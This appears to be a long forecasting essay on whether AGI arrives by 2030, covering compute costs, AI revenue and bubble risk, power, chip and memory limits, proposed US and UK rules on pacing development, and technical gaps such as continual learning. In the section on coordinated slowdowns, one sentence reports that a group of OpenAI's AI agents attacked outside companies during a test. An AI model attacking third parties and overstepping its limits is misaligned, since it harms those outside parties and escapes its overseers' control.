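The other published prices give a cost of $1.35 trillion to $2 trillion. If growth continues at fourfold a year, the company would need all of this within 20 months, by about August 2028. A second tenfold increase would follow by spring 2030 and require another 450 gigawatts.

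| For one company | First tenfold rise | Second tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Gigawatts, with today's chips | 5 to 50 | 50 to 500 |
| Building cost at today's prices | $1.7 trillion | $17 trillion |
| Building cost if compute per dollar improves 30% a year | About $1.1 trillion | About $7 trillion |
| Finished by, at fourfold growth a year | August 2028 | Spring 2030 |

The figures in the third row are slightly too low because they assume that the company buys everything at the end of each period, when chips are cheapest.

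The first rise would be very expensive but not absurd. Even with cheaper chips, it would cost about $660 billion a year for 20 months, around two-thirds of what the whole world now spends on AI data centres. The second would cost one company about $4.3 trillion a year, roughly 4% of world output. By comparison, spending on building all railroads in the United States averaged about 2.4% of the country's GDP between 1865 and 1890, according to Van Nieuwerburgh.

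Revenue would also have to grow a great deal to support this spending. A gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year when the price of the equipment is spread over its working life. At today's prices, fifty gigawatts would cost $425 billion a year, more than six times Anthropic's current revenue, and five hundred would cost $4.25 trillion.

The annual cost of a gigawatt depends heavily on how long chips last. Epoch AI calculates that it would be about $13 billion if chips had to be replaced after three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven. Google assumes six years for its servers. Chicago Booth points out that faster chips displace the old ones every two or three years and that nobody yet knows what a used chip is worth. But a displaced chip can still do useful work, especially while chips are scarce.

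### By 2030 or much later

This arithmetic is behind a popular argument, made by Benjamin Todd and others, that AGI will probably either come by about 2030 or take much longer. Compute has driven much of the recent progress, and companies can't keep multiplying it at this rate for more than a few years. If they haven't reached AGI by the time money runs short, they will have to continue at a slower pace.

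Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a bigger share of the world's compute. They had 15–20% of it at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry does. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even allowing for better chips. Even just doubling it each year, from $1 trillion in 2027, would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

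*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the spending these forecasts assume can be kept up only until about 2029, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. The paper also estimates that repeating this decade's increase in the compute used to train models on text would take until about 2050.

An invented example shows what this does to a forecast. Suppose each fourfold increase in compute brings a 15% chance of reaching AGI. While compute quadruples every year, the chance is 15% a year, and over four years it adds up to:

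1 − 0.85^4 ≈ 48%

If spending stops growing and compute rises by only the 30% a year that better chips provide, a fourfold increase takes more than five years and the yearly chance of AGI falls to about 3%. Somebody who believes these numbers would give AGI about even odds of arriving by 2030. If it hadn't arrived by then, they would be much more pessimistic about the following years.

The real drop would be more gradual, because old chips keep running after a company stops buying more of them each year. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected roughly the same in 2026, which means two-thirds of the chips' total capacity at the end of the year will be less than a year old. If the industry then spent the same amount in 2027 on chips that were 30% better value, it would add:

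0.67 × 1.3 ≈ 0.87

Total compute would still grow by 87% in the first year of frozen spending and, if nobody retired any chips, by about 60% in the second. Epoch AI is right that there's no reason to expect progress to stop suddenly in 2029.

The argument's arithmetic is good, but its date is less well supported. The argument depends on compute remaining the main driver of progress, so it would fail if researchers found much better methods that needed little compute. It also depends on AI revenue being too small to fund AI's expansion, which optimists dispute.

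### Will revenue pay for the expansion?

In 2025, Epoch AI calculated that if AI companies kept tripling their revenue each year, they would earn hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. So far they are on course. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn roughly $120 billion a year, and the growth they need is easy to work out:

| Yearly growth | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
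|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $180 billion | $270 billion | $405 billion | $610 billion |
| Doubling | $240 billion | $480 billion | $960 billion | $1.9 trillion |
| Tripling | $360 billion | $1.1 trillion | $3.2 trillion | $9.7 trillion |

The consulting firm Bain estimates that the AI industry will need about $2 trillion in new annual revenue by 2030 to pay for the compute to meet the demand it expects, according to interest.co.nz. Two companies that doubled their revenue every year would nearly reach that total by themselves. If their revenue grew 50% a year, they would fall far short, though other companies' AI sales would also count toward the total.

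If revenue kept tripling until 2030, two companies would take in the equivalent of about 8% of today's world output. That could happen only if AI had taken over a large share of the world's work, in which case the forecasters who expect AGI by 2030 would already be right. The spending trend and the forecast depend on each other, because the compute trend can continue only if customers pay that much, which they will do only if AI becomes very capable.

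Some evidence suggests that customers have plenty of room to spend more. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), at the Federal Reserve, found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. They also found that its effect on productivity had been small so far, which may explain the low use. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which is very fast for a business of that size but slower than its capital spending has been growing.

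### The case that it is a bubble

People who call the boom a bubble often point to circular financing. Chipmakers invest in AI companies, which use the money to buy chips, and cloud companies fund the start-ups that rent their servers. Such a deal can make sense, since a supplier may know better than anyone how good its customers are. But it makes demand look stronger than it would if customers had to find the money elsewhere, and one company's failure can hurt several others.

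*Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, rated the risk to the financial system as moderate. But it also warned that the boom can last only if AI companies meet high expectations for their earnings, and that share prices had run far ahead of prices in the debt market, which suggests that lenders were more doubtful than shareholders.

The big cloud companies could probably survive a slump, because their debts are still manageable. Smaller ones are more exposed. Blodget notes that interest rates have been rising and that companies such as CoreWeave have borrowed tens of billions of dollars on the assumption that demand will keep growing extremely fast. CoreWeave's shares fell 12% the day after the news about OpenAI's revenue. Chicago Booth adds that a pension fund that owns technology shares, infrastructure funds and private loans might think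 itself well diversified, even though all three depend on future demand for AI.

Customers pay over $100 billion a year for AI products and Anthropic is close to breaking even, so it's hard to call the whole boom a bubble. But investors have paid in advance for several more years of very fast growth. If revenue only doubled over the next two years, many successful businesses would be unable to pay their debts. AI could keep improving, as the internet did after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, but computing power would no longer grow as fast as the short forecasts assume.

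### What a collapse would do

The wider economy might depend little on this spending. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate the boom's contribution to GDP. Americans are investing about $840 billion a year in data centres and the equipment inside them, or 2.5% of GDP. Yet he estimates that this has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because he assumes that three-quarters of the extra investment goes on imports. The rise in share prices, which makes people feel richer and spend more, brings the total to about 0.6%.

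If the building stopped and the gains in share prices disappeared, the model gives roughly the same effect in reverse, but faster. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, far short of a recession. Furman stresses that this is only one model. It may well miss the panic that spreads when investors discover they have all lent to the same borrowers. If he's right, though, governments would have little economic reason to rescue AI companies.

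AI funding has collapsed twice, in periods known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had achieved far less than its researchers had promised, and funding ended at all but a few British universities. The US defence research agency, DARPA, cut its AI funding sharply around the same time. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. These were expensive to maintain, the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and funders lost interest again.

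The AI winters changed what researchers worked on as much as they changed the number of researchers. Many stopped calling their work AI and chose narrow problems where they could show results. But important ideas kept appearing. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten zip codes. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory, a network design that later became central to speech recognition and translation. Developing a good idea then took a few people and an ordinary computer, so a small group could keep working through a decade of poor funding.

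AI research now depends on hundreds of thousands of rented chips. In another AI winter, companies would still own those chips and could use them for years, and cheap computing might even help universities that can't afford it now. The effect on chip development is a bigger worry. In the earlier winters, computers kept improving because banks, offices and later video game players paid for them. Today data centres provide about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, so if AI companies stopped buying, chips might no longer improve by 30% a year.

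## What could hold the work back even if the money is there?

Even with unlimited money, a company can't buy electricity that the grid can't deliver or chips that no factory has made. There is probably enough of both for one more tenfold increase in a leading company's compute by about 2028, but not for a second by 2030. Governments and companies could also slow the work on purpose. Most of the measures they were discussing in late 2026 would delay human-level AI by weeks or months. Delaying it by many years would probably take a lasting international agreement.

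### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that developers could probably keep increasing the compute used in the largest training runs about fourfold a year until 2030. A run in 2030 might use 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used. Epoch AI expected electricity to become the first limit, followed by chip supply.

Its estimate of the electricity needed starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would need 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by then, less precise arithmetic to double that again, and developers to spread the work over three times as many days:

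5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 208

27 megawatts × 208 ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

Epoch AI thought a single site could have 1 to 5 gigawatts of power by 2030, and that a company could use 2 to 45 gigawatts by linking data centres across the United States. It also expected chipmakers to supply enough chips for training, though its estimate ranged from 20 million to 400 million H100s, the standard Nvidia chip at the time.

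The industry has since grown faster than Epoch AI expected in the study. Its central estimate was that all the AI data centres in the United States would have about 30 gigawatts of capacity in 2030. If Anthropic and OpenAI end 2026 with 5 or 6 gigawatts each, as some analysts expect, they will already have more than a third of that, although some of their capacity may be abroad.

Individual sites have grown quickly too. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle has 1.1 gigawatts and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, the largest site would grow from New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts in mid-2026 to 9 gigawatts around the end of 2028. In April 2025 Epoch AI had projected 9 gigawatts for June 2030, according to PYMNTS's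 *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

### Electricity and places to use it

A company with 5 gigawatts would need 50 to multiply its compute by ten with today's chips. Better chips would reduce that. The 2024 study found that chips' energy efficiency had improved by about 28% a year, and if that continues, a company that quadruples its compute every year will need:

| Compute compared with the end of 2026 | Date | Power for one company |
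|---|---|---|
| Same | End of 2026 | 5 gigawatts |
| 10 times | August 2028 | About 35 gigawatts |
| 100 times | Spring 2030 | About 230 gigawatts |

*What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) cites a projection of 100 gigawatts for AI worldwide in 2030 if growth continues at its 2025 rate. One company might conceivably get 35 of those gigawatts, but not 230, which is nearly half the combined average output of all US power stations in 2023. So electricity should start to limit fourfold growth sometime between 2028 and 2030, about when the money would run short anyway.

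People often make the shortage sound like a lack of power stations. The insurance broker Howden calculates that demand from data centres is growing 19% a year and the grid only 2%, as Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports. But the grid is much bigger. Two per cent of America's 1,200 gigawatts is 24 gigawatts, while 19% of the 40 or so that its data centres could draw in 2024 is less than 8. On those figures, data centres wouldn't need all of the grid's growth until about 2031. (They would need it sooner if AI pushes the 19% up, and they have to share it with everybody else.)

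Gillett argues that America has enough electricity but has difficulty getting it to the right place. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* that new transmission lines and grid connections can take years. In *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, Mills (2026) reports a warning from Goldman Sachs that the grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck. Patrizio (2026) reported in July, in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, that as much as half of the data center capacity planned for 2026 could be late.

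Arshad reports that companies are turning to building their own gas plants to get around the grid. The 2024 study estimated that the equipment to power a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips, so a company with $10 billion of idle chips can afford to overpay for electricity and has good reason to. But the study also estimated that a rapid expansion of gas or solar power would take three to five years from the decision. A plant ordered today might open between late 2029 and late 2031, too late for many of the short forecasts.

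Neighbours may also object. Arshad reported in November 2026 that voters had just increased the pressure on data centres, and people who don't want a data centre nearby are unlikely to want its gas plant either.

Local votes can't stop an industry that can build in the next county or another country. But a good site needs power, land and a grid connection, and moving a project can mean joining a new queue. The votes probably delay individual projects by months or years and the industry as a whole by much less, unless states begin to copy the towns.

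### Chips and memory

The worldwide supply of AI chips is growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the leading companies can increase their own supply faster for a while by taking a bigger share. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped Google AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's amount. That is at least as much computing power as all the H100s made in 2024.

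Memory could be harder to get. AI chips need a lot of special high-speed memory, and in 2024 Epoch AI named the capacity to make it as one of two constraints on chip production. The other was advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into one unit.

Suppose AI's need for memory grows as fast as purchases of AI computing power, which double every nine months. Memory makers can meet some of that need by making less for phones and other computers, but not for long. If AI used a quarter of the world's memory and the makers added no capacity, AI would need all of it 18 months later. The makers will add capacity, and designers may find ways to use less memory, but eventually AI's memory supply will depend mostly on new factories.

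### Why bigger projects take longer

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that construction times would slow the growth of compute even if investors were willing to pay. The argument goes like this:

1. Nobody knows how much money a thousandfold increase in compute would earn. Investors will therefore pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and then decide about the next one.
2. They can't see what it earns until the new compute is in use, so the pace depends on the "lead time" between planning a project and using the results.
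3. Bigger projects have longer lead times, because they need things that nobody has built yet.
4. Each round of investment therefore takes longer than the one before, and compute grows more slowly.

| What a company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
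| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have reached $1 trillion worth in a little over five years, around 2030. Accounting for the longer lead times, Epoch AI pushed its estimate back to about 2035.

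Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would give a date of about 2032. The other three years come from letting the delays accumulate from round to round, so they depend on how long investors are willing to wait for results. Epoch AI also thought it plausible that each tenfold increase adds only four months.

Since then, investors have waited much less than the argument assumes. Anthropic's backers paid for data centres before the company had earned most of its revenue. Builders have also been quick. Epoch AI itself noted that xAI finished its first Colossus site in 122 days, and Epoch AI (2025) later found that a gigawatt-scale data centre can be built in two years or less. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had found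 a doubling time of nine months for the leading machines in earlier years, so growth in the largest systems has sped up.

The argument could still prove right about chip factories. The table gives the longest wait for spending of $300 billion a year, and the industry as a whole now spends far more than that. Chipmakers expected some of this demand, but any factory they start planning now will open in about 2031. If they have planned too few, no amount of money can fix the shortage before then. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in new capacity has slowed since 2024, though the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

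### Taiwan and the export controls

TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and most of its leading factories are in Taiwan, which China claims. A war or blockade could cut off most of the supply at once. Existing chips would keep working, but the world's compute would almost stop growing, and replacing the factories would take years. TSMC's plant in Arizona was expected to take about three years to build, not counting permits. Forecasts that extrapolate compute should make an exception for a conflict over Taiwan, as Legg's old forecast did for nuclear war.

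A shortage of chips can hold the work back, as China's position shows. China has plenty of electricity, but the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to it, so it has to rely heavily on domestic ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in the country, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Some restricted chips still reach China. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about chips diverted there through a company called Megaspeed, and he said he hadn't known.

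Export controls on chips to China don't reduce the supply for the American companies that most forecasts are about, and may increase it. They affect when human-level AI arrives mainly because a bigger lead over China would make American politicians less afraid to slow its development.

### Why companies don't slow down together

The AI Futures Project leaves deliberate slowdowns out of its forecasts. But in its November post, Lifland and colleagues both forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

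Many people inside the companies want to go slower too. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one is needed. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside companies during a test. He thought even an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the danger.

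Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a standard puzzle from game theory to explain why AI companies don't just slow down. Two companies might both prefer going slowly together to racing each other. But if only one slows down, it loses the market to the one that races, so each races whatever it expects the other to do.

A binding agreement would solve this, but American competition law makes one risky because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look a lot like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter companies even from clearly beneficial cooperation. According to Lawfare, one leading company expects it would slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did the same. Amodei also says that some kinds of coordination will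 need government support.

An agreement among American companies wouldn't bind Chinese ones. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

### What the proposed laws would do

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a regulator in the US Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, November 2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed an international "Manchester Compact" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026).

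| Proposal | What it would do to the pace | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |
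| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pauses advanced AI development and outlaws superintelligence and its listed "precursors" | Introduced in September, not law |
| Manchester Compact | Covers human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use | Britain will promote it as G20 president in 2027 |

A law governing model releases may do little to delay AGI. Under the MONITOR Act, a company could presumably still use an unapproved model internally for research, the use that forecasts of early AGI depend on most. Delayed releases would reduce the company's revenue, and eventually the amount of compute it could afford. Hashim and colleagues also think the act would largely formalise what the Trump administration already does.

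The SAFE AI Act is different because it covers internal use. It would let regulators limit the growth of capabilities, or of the inputs to developing them, and in effect ban fully automated AI research. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, which would be extremely fast, they would start in July 2028, later than the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive. The exception is the power to order emergency halts, which would start almost immediately.

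The FRONTIER Act now has weaker formal support. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July had sponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), but Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised one. The Manchester Compact, as announced, sets no limit on the speed of AI development. It could still make a limit easier to agree on later, because countries would already be inspecting each other's AI companies.

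### How much would a slowdown move the date?

Amodei's main proposal is that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026) models the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and estimates that, if every company did this for every improvement from January 2027, a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive about two months later and Top-Expert-Dominating AI three and a half to five months later.

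Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. If it kept this up throughout, the same milestones would be delayed by about two and four weeks, respectively. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, could hardly find words for how inadequate he thought this was. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because researchers would keep working with the previous model. For the same reason, postponing a large training run by six weeks delays progress by only two or three days in Lifland's model, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low.

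These estimates are for particular measures. The best source on how likely anybody is to adopt something stronger is a panel of Swift Centre forecasters, whose results Oscar published in December 2026 in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. The panel gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing of any kind delays Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by a year or more. When Oscar combined the panel's answers with the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the median dates moved seven to nine months later. His calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is coming soon or late, which he doubts.

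There are decent reasons to expect more than that. Politicians have moved quickly. In mid-September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported senators saying that none of their AI bills was going anywhere, but by December Congress had three detailed proposals to regulate the leading developers. Some of the people who would have to obey a speed limit are asking for one. A disaster caused by AI could also change minds quickly, and several of the Swift forecasters thought a long slowdown might require one.

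Enforcing an international delay also looks more practical than people tend to assume. The AI Futures Project has proposed a deal that would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox explain that about 99% of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare and inspect, and that the monitoring hardware might add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new centre. This concentration leaves AI vulnerable to a chip shortage, but it also makes AI fairly easy to police. A secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up.

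But the people who proposed the deal give it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. Under President Trump's September agreement with the AI companies, as Basu (2026) summarised it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the companies are to press ahead and police themselves. A federal slowdown would need the president's support or a two-thirds majority in both chambers of Congress. If the short forecasts are right, there is hardly any time to arrange one. Four of the eight Swift forecasters put the chance of even a one-month delay by government order at 25–30%, and the other four put it at 55–70%. Those who gave the lower estimates tended to be the ones who expected AI soonest.

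A forecaster who expects human-level AI in 2027 or 2028 should therefore add some months for a slowdown and keep a smaller chance of a delay of several years. This changes the odds for a particular year a lot. In Oscar's illustration, the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of 2028 falls from about 80% to 60%. The odds for the next ten years change much less, because an AI that arrives a year or two late still arrives within the decade. Delays matter more to a forecaster whose median is in the mid-2030s, because two years could push the arrival past the deadline and there would be more time for shortages and new laws to cause a delay.

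## Are there technical obstacles that more money would not remove?

There may be technical obstacles that more money would not remove, but nobody has shown that one exists. An AI company can overcome some obstacles by paying for more compute, data or staff, but one that requires a new idea could hold up AGI at any level of funding. Several well-known researchers think AI lacks at least one such idea. As of late 2026, the most plausible obstacles of this kind are getting AI to learn on the job and to do good work that no computer can check. Researchers have largely overcome some obstacles that looked just as serious a year ago.

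### Costs and missing ideas

The natural way to tell the two apart is to spend more and see whether results improve. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 1% of its tasks, and every tenfold increase in compute halves that rate. To get the rate down to 0.1%, its developer would need:

log2(10) ≈ 3.3 tenfold increases

10^3.3 ≈ 2,000 times the compute

Halving the mistakes takes ten times the compute, which money can buy. But the leading companies can probably manage only one more tenfold increase before 2030, so for a forecast about the next few years, the expense is almost as serious an obstacle as a missing idea. A new method that halved the mistakes without extra compute would cut the compute needed for a given error rate by a factor of ten.

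When extra spending achieves nothing, researchers may be missing an idea, but the cause can also be trivial. In July 2026 OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved old open problems in mathematics, did badly on the simple puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score tripled once the researchers let it keep its reasoning between moves and compress old material when it ran short of space. With these changes, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Someone who had seen only the original score could easily have concluded that language models can't explore unfamiliar worlds.

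Some people think more money could close every remaining gap. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that if AI can't do a job, a company can pay enough people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. That should work for jobs that many people do in much the same way. It is much less promising for jobs that depend on one firm's customers and habits, since each firm would need its own recordings. Nobody can record a discovery that hasn't been made yet, though recordings of earlier discoveries might help AI make new ones.

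OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, takes nearly the opposite view. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that the years from about 2020 to 2025 were an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He didn't believe that 100 times the scale would transform everything. In the 1990s, he said, researchers had good ideas but lacked the computers to prove them, whereas now there are more companies than ideas. Ideas needn't be expensive to test. AlexNet, which set off the deep learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips. The experiments in the original paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, each used 64 at most.

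Money can still pay more people to look for ideas, but it can't determine when they will find one. Sutskever expected AI that learns as well as a person to take five to twenty years, arriving between around 2030 and 2045. He thinks something basic is missing, but that it could well be found within the decade.

### Learning on the job

Once developers finish training a language model, its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed. The model can use whatever is in its context, the text it is processing, but it loses what it learned there when the context fills or the task ends, unless something saves it. Most people, by contrast, learn on the job and are far more useful after six months than on their first day.

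Developers could keep training the model, but a neural network that learns new material tends to lose some of the old, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. They would also have to check every altered copy for safety.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks this makes language models a dead end. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that they imitate what people say and can't learn from what happens when they act. He wants systems that keep learning from experience. Optimists about scaling like to quote his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge. Sutton regards the text that language models are trained on as human knowledge, so he doesn't think the essay supports their view.

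Sutskever agrees about continual learning and would redefine the goal because of it. He told Patel that if AGI means already knowing how to do every job, a human isn't an AGI. He imagines a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little at first and then learns programming or medicine.

The best recent evidence against this obstacle comes from systems that learn by taking notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that play ARC-AGI-3 without training on the test games. An agent tries a few moves to check a guess about the rules. It then writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, which it can still read after its context has run out. The best entry scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, using one graphics chip for nine hours.

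So notes can partly replace memory, and with bigger contexts and better notes, more money might solve the rest of the problem. But a puzzle game has far fewer rules than an office, and much of what an experienced employee knows is hard to write down. A more convincing test would be to leave an AI in a job for a year and see whether it improves as much as a new employee would.

Sutskever's company may soon offer some evidence. Gilad's *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (2026) reports that it has raised $7 billion and that its product is meant to overcome the memory limits of existing models and let them adapt to each user in real time. It still wants more compute, and in July it gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

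### Learning from few examples

A child hears roughly 100 million words by the age of 13. Developers train a large language model on perhaps 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model needs a few hundred thousand times as much text.

There is a neat way to see how far money alone could close that gap. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for a model's error in predicting text, L, from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens it trains on, D:

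L = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

The second term is the error from the model being too small, and the third is the error from having too little text. When a developer divides its compute between the two as well as possible, the second term is about 0.82 times the third (0.28 ÷ 0.34). Now suppose money is no object and the model is infinitely large. The second term disappears, so the third can grow to 1.82 times its old size without making the total any worse. The developer can then manage with less text by a factor of:

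1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 8.5

Unlimited spending on size therefore saves only a factor of 8.5, while the gap is a factor of hundreds of thousands. The formula describes one way of training, and a different method would have a different formula. But a shortfall this large is roughly what we would expect if an idea were missing.

People disagree about why humans need so little text. Yann LeCun, whose network learned to read zip codes in 1989, points out that children also see. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun reckons that the optic nerves carry around 2 megabytes a second:

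16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

That is slightly more than all the text in a large model's training, at three bytes a token. On this account, children don't learn from especially little data, and language models have been learning from the wrong material. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* raises the good objection that blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. They shouldn't if the amount of sensory data mattered so much. The essay also doubts that children learn fast by choosing what to explore, because their choices don't look especially clever.

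Evolution may have given people a head start in learning. Sutskever accepts this for seeing and moving, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped. He told Patel that people may have "better machine learning, period".

Researchers are making progress with small amounts of data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand grid puzzles, in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics chip. It solved 44% of the first ARC test but only 7% of the harder second test. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that another small model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the second test's public leaderboard by December 2026. That model has 76 million parameters, and the one Frieder used has over 2,000 times as many.

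A model needs far more text than a teenager does to learn the same things. This is wasteful, but a company pays for the training only once and can then run as many copies of the model as it has chips for. The inefficiency becomes an obstacle where there isn't enough text to learn from, such as in a new field of research or inside a particular firm.

### Unfamiliar problems

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that neural networks do well on problems similar to their training examples but badly on less similar ones. He thinks more training data only hides this weakness, and that AI also needs explicit rules and symbols. Goertzel, who wants to combine language models with logical reasoning, takes a similar view.

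Sutskever also told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks AI models resemble the first. He suspects that companies make the problem worse, without quite meaning to, by choosing training exercises that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on.

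The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC tests to get around that sort of preparation. In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, puts the system in a small game without explaining the rules or the goal. In the contest results of December 4, 2026, Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. Faisal reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. The teams had to run their systems offline on modest hardware, so they didn't win by outspending anyone at test time, though some must owe a lot to the money spent training their base models.

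On ARC-AGI-3 the scores depend heavily on what a model can remember:

| Model | Standard set-up | Keeps its reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

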